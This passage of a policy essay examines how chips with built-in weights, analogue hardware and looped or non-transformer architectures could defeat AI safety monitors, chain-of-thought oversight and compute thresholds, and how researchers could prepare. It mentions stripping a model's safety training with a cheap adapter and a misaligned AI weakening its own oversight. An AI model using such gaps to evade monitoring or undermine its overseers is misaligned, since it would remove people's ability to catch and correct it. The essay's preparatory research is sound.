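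Such a chip runs only one model. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) explains that owners can change a small set of add-on weights, called a LoRA adapter, but any larger change means making a new chip. This has some advantages for safety, since an inspector who identified the chip would know which model it contained, and the main weights couldn't drift from the version the developer tested. But the fixed weights are less of an obstacle to deliberate misuse than they seem. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat by training a LoRA adapter, for $200 and with a single GPU.

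Mistakes become much harder to correct when the weights are built into the chip. If someone discovered a hidden backdoor in an ordinary model, the developer could replace the weights on its servers the same day. With built-in weights, the developer would have to try an adapter, put a filter around the model or replace the hardware. Taalas says that only two of the chip's hundred or so layers have to change for a new model, and that preparing a design takes about two months. That is very slow for a security fix, though quick for a chip, and customers who own the old chips could keep running them.

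Most interpretability work would still be usable, because researchers could study a GPU copy of the model. Monitoring the chip in use would be harder, because activations may never leave it unless the designers provide a way to read them. A probe invented a year later might not work on the chip at all. At 17,000 tokens a second, a model also writes about a million tokens a minute, so a monitor that has to approve each action before it happens would either need similar hardware or slow the model enough to lose much of the benefit.

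**Analogue** chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, **photonic** chips use light, and **neuromorphic** chips imitate the electrical spikes of neurons. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered optical computing mostly speculative and neuromorphic chips mainly useful for inference. Extropic's Z1 is a more recent, related device whose circuits run at such low power that they behave randomly. The company's *Z1T* (2026) reports energy savings of more than 100-fold over GPUs for Extropic's own family of transformer-like models. Extropic proposes using Z1 alongside ordinary chips.

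A circuit of this kind doesn't do floating-point operations. The European threshold counts only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading, the counted compute for a model trained on such hardware would be close to zero. California also counts integer operations, which covers some digital chips but not a circuit whose voltage settles at random. If the energy savings extended to training, a facility that now needs 100 megawatts might need only 1 megawatt, making it much harder to detect from its power supply.

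Z1 produces numbers by averaging many random samples. If one sample typically varies by $\sigma$, the average of $n$ samples varies by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

so a hundred times as many samples makes the result only ten times as precise. An inspector who repeated part of a training run could check that the results agreed within this margin, but a small hidden change might pass as noise. Extropic's averages do come out as ordinary lists of numbers, which a monitor could read when they pass to the next chip. In some other analogue designs, training would adjust the weights to the imperfections of a particular device. A correction that worked on one copy might then fail on the next, and developers would have to test each one.

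### How chips and architectures change each other

A new chip may also bring in a new architecture, because designs that suit the available chips have an advantage, which Hooker calls the hardware lottery. For example, each basic unit of Extropic's Z1 chip connects to 16 others. In an ordinary transformer layer, every output can depend on every input, which for DiffusionGemma would mean 2,816 connections for each output. Extropic therefore had to design sparser models for Z1, and it expects that hardware of this kind will eventually lead to a "whole new breed of models". Safety researchers would then have to deal with a new architecture as well as new hardware, and the new architecture might be the worse problem.

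Building weights into the chip could push developers towards looping, because every weight takes up space and a loop reuses the same weights. A chip with 8 billion weights that ran all its layers four times would do about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion. Adding loops would take more time but no extra silicon. A company that bought such chips to save electricity could end up with models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Similarly, inference chips with little fast memory favour state-space layers, whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

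Hardware could also discourage changes to models, because chips with built-in weights are worthwhile only if models stay the same for a while. Nexithon Technologies sees this as AMD's gamble, since leading models change every few months. If the gamble succeeded, the chips would help keep the transformer in use, along with most existing safety tools.

### Whether supply stays concentrated and rules keep up

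Supporters of compute governance can reasonably reply to much of this that new designs still have to be made in a factory, and very few factories are suitable. Taalas's first chip came from TSMC, like most of the GPUs it would compete with. Designing an unusual chip may be getting easier much faster than manufacturing one. 华尔街见闻's *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026) describes an unemployed engineer who studied Taalas's patents and wrote a 7,000-line program to turn a model into a circuit. He said his design could be twice as fast, but he was broke and had to ask online for a cheap way to get the chip made.

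This answer would fail if a new device worked well when made on older production lines, which many more companies have. Sastry and colleagues thought neuromorphic chips would probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term, but that supply chain as a whole is much less concentrated than its most advanced part.

Governments can also redefine the rules, though their record of doing so is mixed. American export controls have changed often. Officials closed loopholes in the first rules, of October 2022, a year later, and the rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its announcement. But some gaps last longer. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department had to clarify that Chinese-owned companies outside China need licences, a requirement that dated from 2023. Officials have also loosened the controls. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the relaxation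 in January carried out a deal in which the US government would receive 25% of the sales.

Compute thresholds have hardly moved. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still set the threshold at $10^{25}$ operations as of 27 July 2026, although the article requires the Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Numbers outside the law are easier to change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) and Freshfields describe how the Commission raised its guide figure for a general-purpose model from $10^{22}$ in the draft to $10^{23}$ in the final version within months.

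California made its threshold harder to adjust. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change who was covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The state's technology department must instead recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act. This meets Sastry and colleagues' advice that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold will change when needed.

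The pressure in Europe is to raise the threshold, because Bertuzzi and others complain that dozens of models will soon pass it, but a much more efficient architecture would be a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues suggest using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than all models above a fixed level of ability. That would deal with steady growth, but a model with a new architecture might be among the most capable in the world and nowhere near the top 20 by compute.

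As a fallback, European law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. But the Commission would first have to find out what the model can do. It would again have to rely on behavioural tests, whose results are hardest to interpret for this kind of system.

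## What preparation would consist of, and how much of it exists

Regulators in that position would be better off if somebody had developed and tested new methods beforehand. Cryptographers did something similar when they agreed on replacements for the mathematics that protects most internet traffic before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break it.

### How cryptographers prepared for quantum computers

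Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. RSA, the oldest widely used form, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography serves the same purpose with shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, and his method also works against elliptic curves.

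SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the security researcher Steven Bellovin, recounts how the US National Security Agency (NSA) changed its encryption advice. In 2005 the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to avoid spending much on the switch and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms, although none had been standardized.

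The US standards agency, NIST, called for proposals in 2016. It assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and chose the best 15 with the help of cryptographers around the world. It published its first three standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). ML-KEM sets up secret keys and ML-DSA signs messages. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA also signs messages but uses different mathematics, so it can take over if someone breaks ML-DSA. NIST kept evaluating further backups.

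Cryptographers also tried to make algorithms easier to replace, a goal they call crypto agility. When two computers open a secure connection, they first agree on a set of algorithms that both support. Engineers can therefore add a new algorithm and later remove the old one without redesigning everything else. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* that many older systems lacked this flexibility. The move from Triple DES, an encryption standard of the 1990s, to its successor AES took 23 years. Even a well-planned swap can have drawbacks, such as larger signatures. An ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, about six times as many as an RSA signature of similar strength against ordinary computers.

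The switch became more urgent in December 2026, when US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies moved the migration of their own systems forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Amazon, Apple, Google and other large companies backed the call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

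If NIST had not started ten years earlier, these companies would have had no agreed standard to switch to. But having a substitute ready is only part of being prepared. More than two years after the standards came out, two of the world's leading technology companies were still years from finishing the switch.

### Where the comparison fails

Cryptographers knew which attack to expect, so they could check each candidate against it long before anyone could carry it out, whereas nobody knows what the next dominant architecture will be. Cryptographers also had a reason to act early, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. That matters to an agency that, as SMBlog notes, wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Safety researchers mostly lack this reason, since testing a deception monitor on an architecture that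 nobody uses doesn't protect anyone today.

However, the attack that hurried the switch was probably not the one cryptographers had expected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's guidance that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves and that the attack doesn't need a quantum computer. The new standards helped anyway because they rely on different mathematics.

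There was some luck in this, since the AI companies could have found a serious weakness in the new standards instead. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was also meant to resist quantum computers. One way to rely less on luck is to use old and new methods together, so that an attacker would have to break both. Valsorda points out that the NSA now accepts a hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, after previously advising against such a hybrid.

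Safety researchers could apply the same idea without predicting the next architecture. They would choose substitutes likely to fail for different reasons and run the old tool alongside the new one for a while.

### Listing what each safety claim depends on

The NSA's guidance tells operators to record which algorithms each of their systems uses. A developer could make a similar inventory of its safety claims. For a claim that its monitor would catch an agent trying to sabotage code, the developer would list each property the claim needs, such as the agent having to reason in text. It would also record how it measures each property, when it last did so, and what evidence would remain if the property were lost. If all the remaining evidence also came from the agent's written reasoning, the claim would have no real backup. Taylor recommends research on which monitoring methods are likely to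 fail together.

This would mostly cost staff time, probably a few weeks per model for a team that already writes safety arguments. Outsiders have done some of the general work. Taylor and colleagues examined five sources of evidence for overseers, including a model's behaviour, its memory and training for honesty. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought:

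1. The model has to write out its complex reasoning.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows up in the text.
5. Reading the text reveals more than watching the model's actions alone.

A new architecture most directly threatens the first condition, and if that fails the others are of little use.

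An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety argument shows why it helps to state assumptions. DeepMind had assumed that AI systems working inside a company would be overseen at least as well as human employees. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not demonstrated this and that it might not stay true. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging software later used to oversee AI systems, a misaligned system could weaken its own oversight. Reviewers could challenge a stated assumption about architecture in the same way.

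### Testing tools on other designs

The most direct preparation would be to test each new safety tool on at least one model that isn't an ordinary transformer, in a case where researchers know the right answer. For example, they could train both Loop-9B and an ordinary transformer to lie about whether they had tested their code. Then they could build probes for each model by the same procedure and compare how often the probes detected the lie.

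The cost varies a great deal. Wang and Reid needed a few hours to fit their lenses to a looped model, but Barez and colleagues say that training one kind of tool for tracing features across layers can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for a leading chip, 5,000 GPU-hours would cost $28,000. A university group could afford this occasionally, but probably not for every paper.

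Several small groups already do this kind of testing, including EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that ran the first tests on Mamba. Tests of the tools that matter most for safety, such as deception monitors, are largely missing for large models with new architectures.

Researchers also need suitable models to test. The best would be matched pairs, in which a transformer and an alternative learn from the same data with the same amount of computation. Otherwise, if a probe fails on the alternative, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the training data is to blame. The computing cost of training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using the same chip price and speed as Sastry and colleagues, would be roughly

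$$\frac{6\times(7\times10^{9})\times10^{12}}{0.3\times9.9\times10^{14}}\times\frac{\$5.60}{3600}\approx\$220{,}000$$

A pair would therefore cost about $440,000, plus salaries and failed runs. That is the size of a moderate research grant. Models of this size would be too weak for researchers to learn much about sophisticated scheming, but researchers could use them to test whether a probe or a form of safety training works at all.

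Researchers mostly use whatever models companies and universities have released for other reasons. The choice is fairly wide, including Mamba, LLaDA and GLM-5.4, but it could narrow if developers stopped publishing weights. No institute seems to maintain a collection of matched models for safety research.

### Warning signs and time to act

Davies and Bearman propose an indicator for each of their five conditions. Qualified outsiders would get access to a model's raw chain of thought and the relevant details of its architecture. Developers would also report how legible and how faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the reasoning improves the monitor's performance. Davies and Bearman chose these from 21 candidates, based partly on how informative they were and how easily developers could report them.

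Their audit covered disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. None of the three reported all five indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one developer. Davies and Bearman take this as evidence that developers could report the full set, and they expect this to require fairly little extra work because developers already publish system cards. That seems right for the scores, but details of an architecture are more sensitive, which is why they would go only to qualified outsiders. Most of the current figures also come from private tests that nobody else can repeat.

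An indicator prompts action only if someone has decided in advance what reading would require it. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of planted sabotage when it reads an agent's reasoning and 60% when it sees only the actions, a gain of 20 percentage points. A developer could promise to hold a review before its next release if the gain fell below 10 points. Without such a promise, the developer can report a decline and carry on. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra despite its lower monitorability, so the threat of bad publicity may not be enough. Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it still considers the reasoning legible.

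These indicators measure damage to one kind of oversight, and some would change only after a developer had adopted a new design. Researchers would get more warning by looking for a shift directly. One sign would be a new design that gains on the transformer as models get larger, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale. A public research group could run such comparisons at small scale every year, though it might miss a design whose advantage appears only in very large models.

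A warning is useful only if there is time to respond. A developer could reserve a fixed period between settling on a new design and releasing a model that uses it. Its staff and outside testers would use that time to rerun their tools on cases with known answers and repair any tools that failed. Three months would have been enough for Wang and Reid's work on looped models or for OpenAI's study of falling monitorability, although neither produced a finished safeguard.

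Setting aside time for testing would delay the release, which could be very expensive for a company in a close race. Giving testers an early prototype while the main model is still training would avoid much of the delay. Reports on unreleased prototypes, which Redwood Research has requested, would help with this. But no leading developer appears to have promised a minimum period for testing a new architecture, and the UK AI Security Institute ran out of time before finishing its tests of Astra.

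### Work that assumes less about the system

Some safety work needs little or no change when the architecture changes. Theories of agency and abstraction are the usual examples. Logging is a more practical one, because investigators need good records of what an AI agent did, whatever kind of system it is. Taylor lists logging, incident response and the ability to reproduce incidents among the neglected areas of oversight. Much research on AI control would also apply to a new architecture with little or no change.

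A funder could reserve a share of its money for such work and ask every applicant which of their results would still hold if models stopped using attention or stopped reasoning in text. The extra paperwork would be trivial, but the reserved money would no longer go to problems with current models, some of which are urgent. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that too much spending on interpretability, their own field, could delay simpler safeguards.

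### How much of the field looks beyond transformers

No one seems to have published a count of AI safety papers or grants that deal with architectures other than transformers. Surveys of interpretability give a rough idea for that part of the field. Barez and colleagues devote less than two of about 128 pages of main text to whether their methods transfer beyond transformers. They say that the aims of the main research programmes are largely independent of architecture, but that the standard methods and best-known studies focus almost entirely on transformers.

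*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review prepared for the funder Schmidt Sciences, includes a "broader range of models and model families" as one of seven topics in its section on applications. So the field recognises the gap. But a survey's contents are a poor measure of how researchers spend their time, and many methods developed on transformers turn out to work on other architectures. Perhaps a few per cent of interpretability research tests language models other than transformers, but this is only a guess.

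More organisations work on the narrower question of whether new designs will hide a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have all published on it. Much less work deals with models that keep learning after release, even though continual learning would disrupt more safety methods than looping or diffusion would. Work on unusual hardware is rarer still. Preparation has mostly followed the changes developers are already making, which is sensible but leaves the field poorly prepared for less familiar ones.

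### How to divide the effort

A simple model helps to show when it makes sense to move people away from current systems. Let $p$ be the probability of a shift and $t$ the fraction of a project's value that would survive it. If the project would be worth 1 without a shift, its expected value is

$$V=(1-p)+pt$$

Compare this with general work that would be worth 0.6 whether or not a shift happened. Someone who thinks a shift has a 40% chance and would destroy half of the project's value gets

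$$V=0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$$

and should work on current models. Someone who thinks a shift has a 50% chance and would leave nothing gets $V=0.5$, and should choose the general work. The two options are equal when $p(1-t)=0.4$. If half the value survives, a shift would have to be 80% likely before general work was the better choice.

For the hybrids and lightly looped models that developers are now adopting, $t$ is probably well above a half, because most tools have needed only retraining or moderate changes. For Byrnes's brain-like systems, it could be close to zero. The figure of 0.6 is the weakest part of the calculation. Few of the theories have faced a practical test, so general work might be worth the same in both cases only because it is worth almost nothing in either.

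The model also treats the choice as all or nothing, but the first few people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few. Suppose that the return from each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort put in, and that a share $x$ goes to current models. The total value is then

$$V\sqrt{x}+0.6\sqrt{1-x}$$

which is greatest when

$$x=\frac{V^2}{V^2+0.6^2}$$

The best share for current models is 64% with $V=0.8$ and 41% with $V=0.5$. The two people in the example disagree about which work is better, but they would divide a budget fairly similarly. Both would spend far more on general work than the field seems to spend on other architectures, though general work isn't the same as work on other architectures, and the square root is only an assumption.

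Urgency favours work on current models. A monitor that prevents a disaster next year is useful even if it no longer works five years later, so $p$ should be the chance of a shift during the period when the work is needed. At the rough historical rate of one shift in 14 years, the chance of a shift in any given year is about 7%, so a project that delivers its benefit within a year would keep at least 0.93 of its full value even with $t=0$, though the true rate could be much higher.

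The model also takes $t$ as given, although researchers can find out more about it. Suppose that $p=0.5$ and that $t$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. Work on current models is then worth either 0.5 or 0.9, for an average of 0.7, so without more information it beats the general work. A test that revealed $t$ in advance would let people switch to general work in the bad case, and the average would rise to

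$$\frac{0.6+0.9}{2}=0.75$$

That is a gain of about 7%. If the field spent $100 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain would be worth about $7 million, which is the computing cost of roughly sixteen matched pairs of models. Real tests would be less conclusive than this, but they could be much less informative and still pay for themselves.
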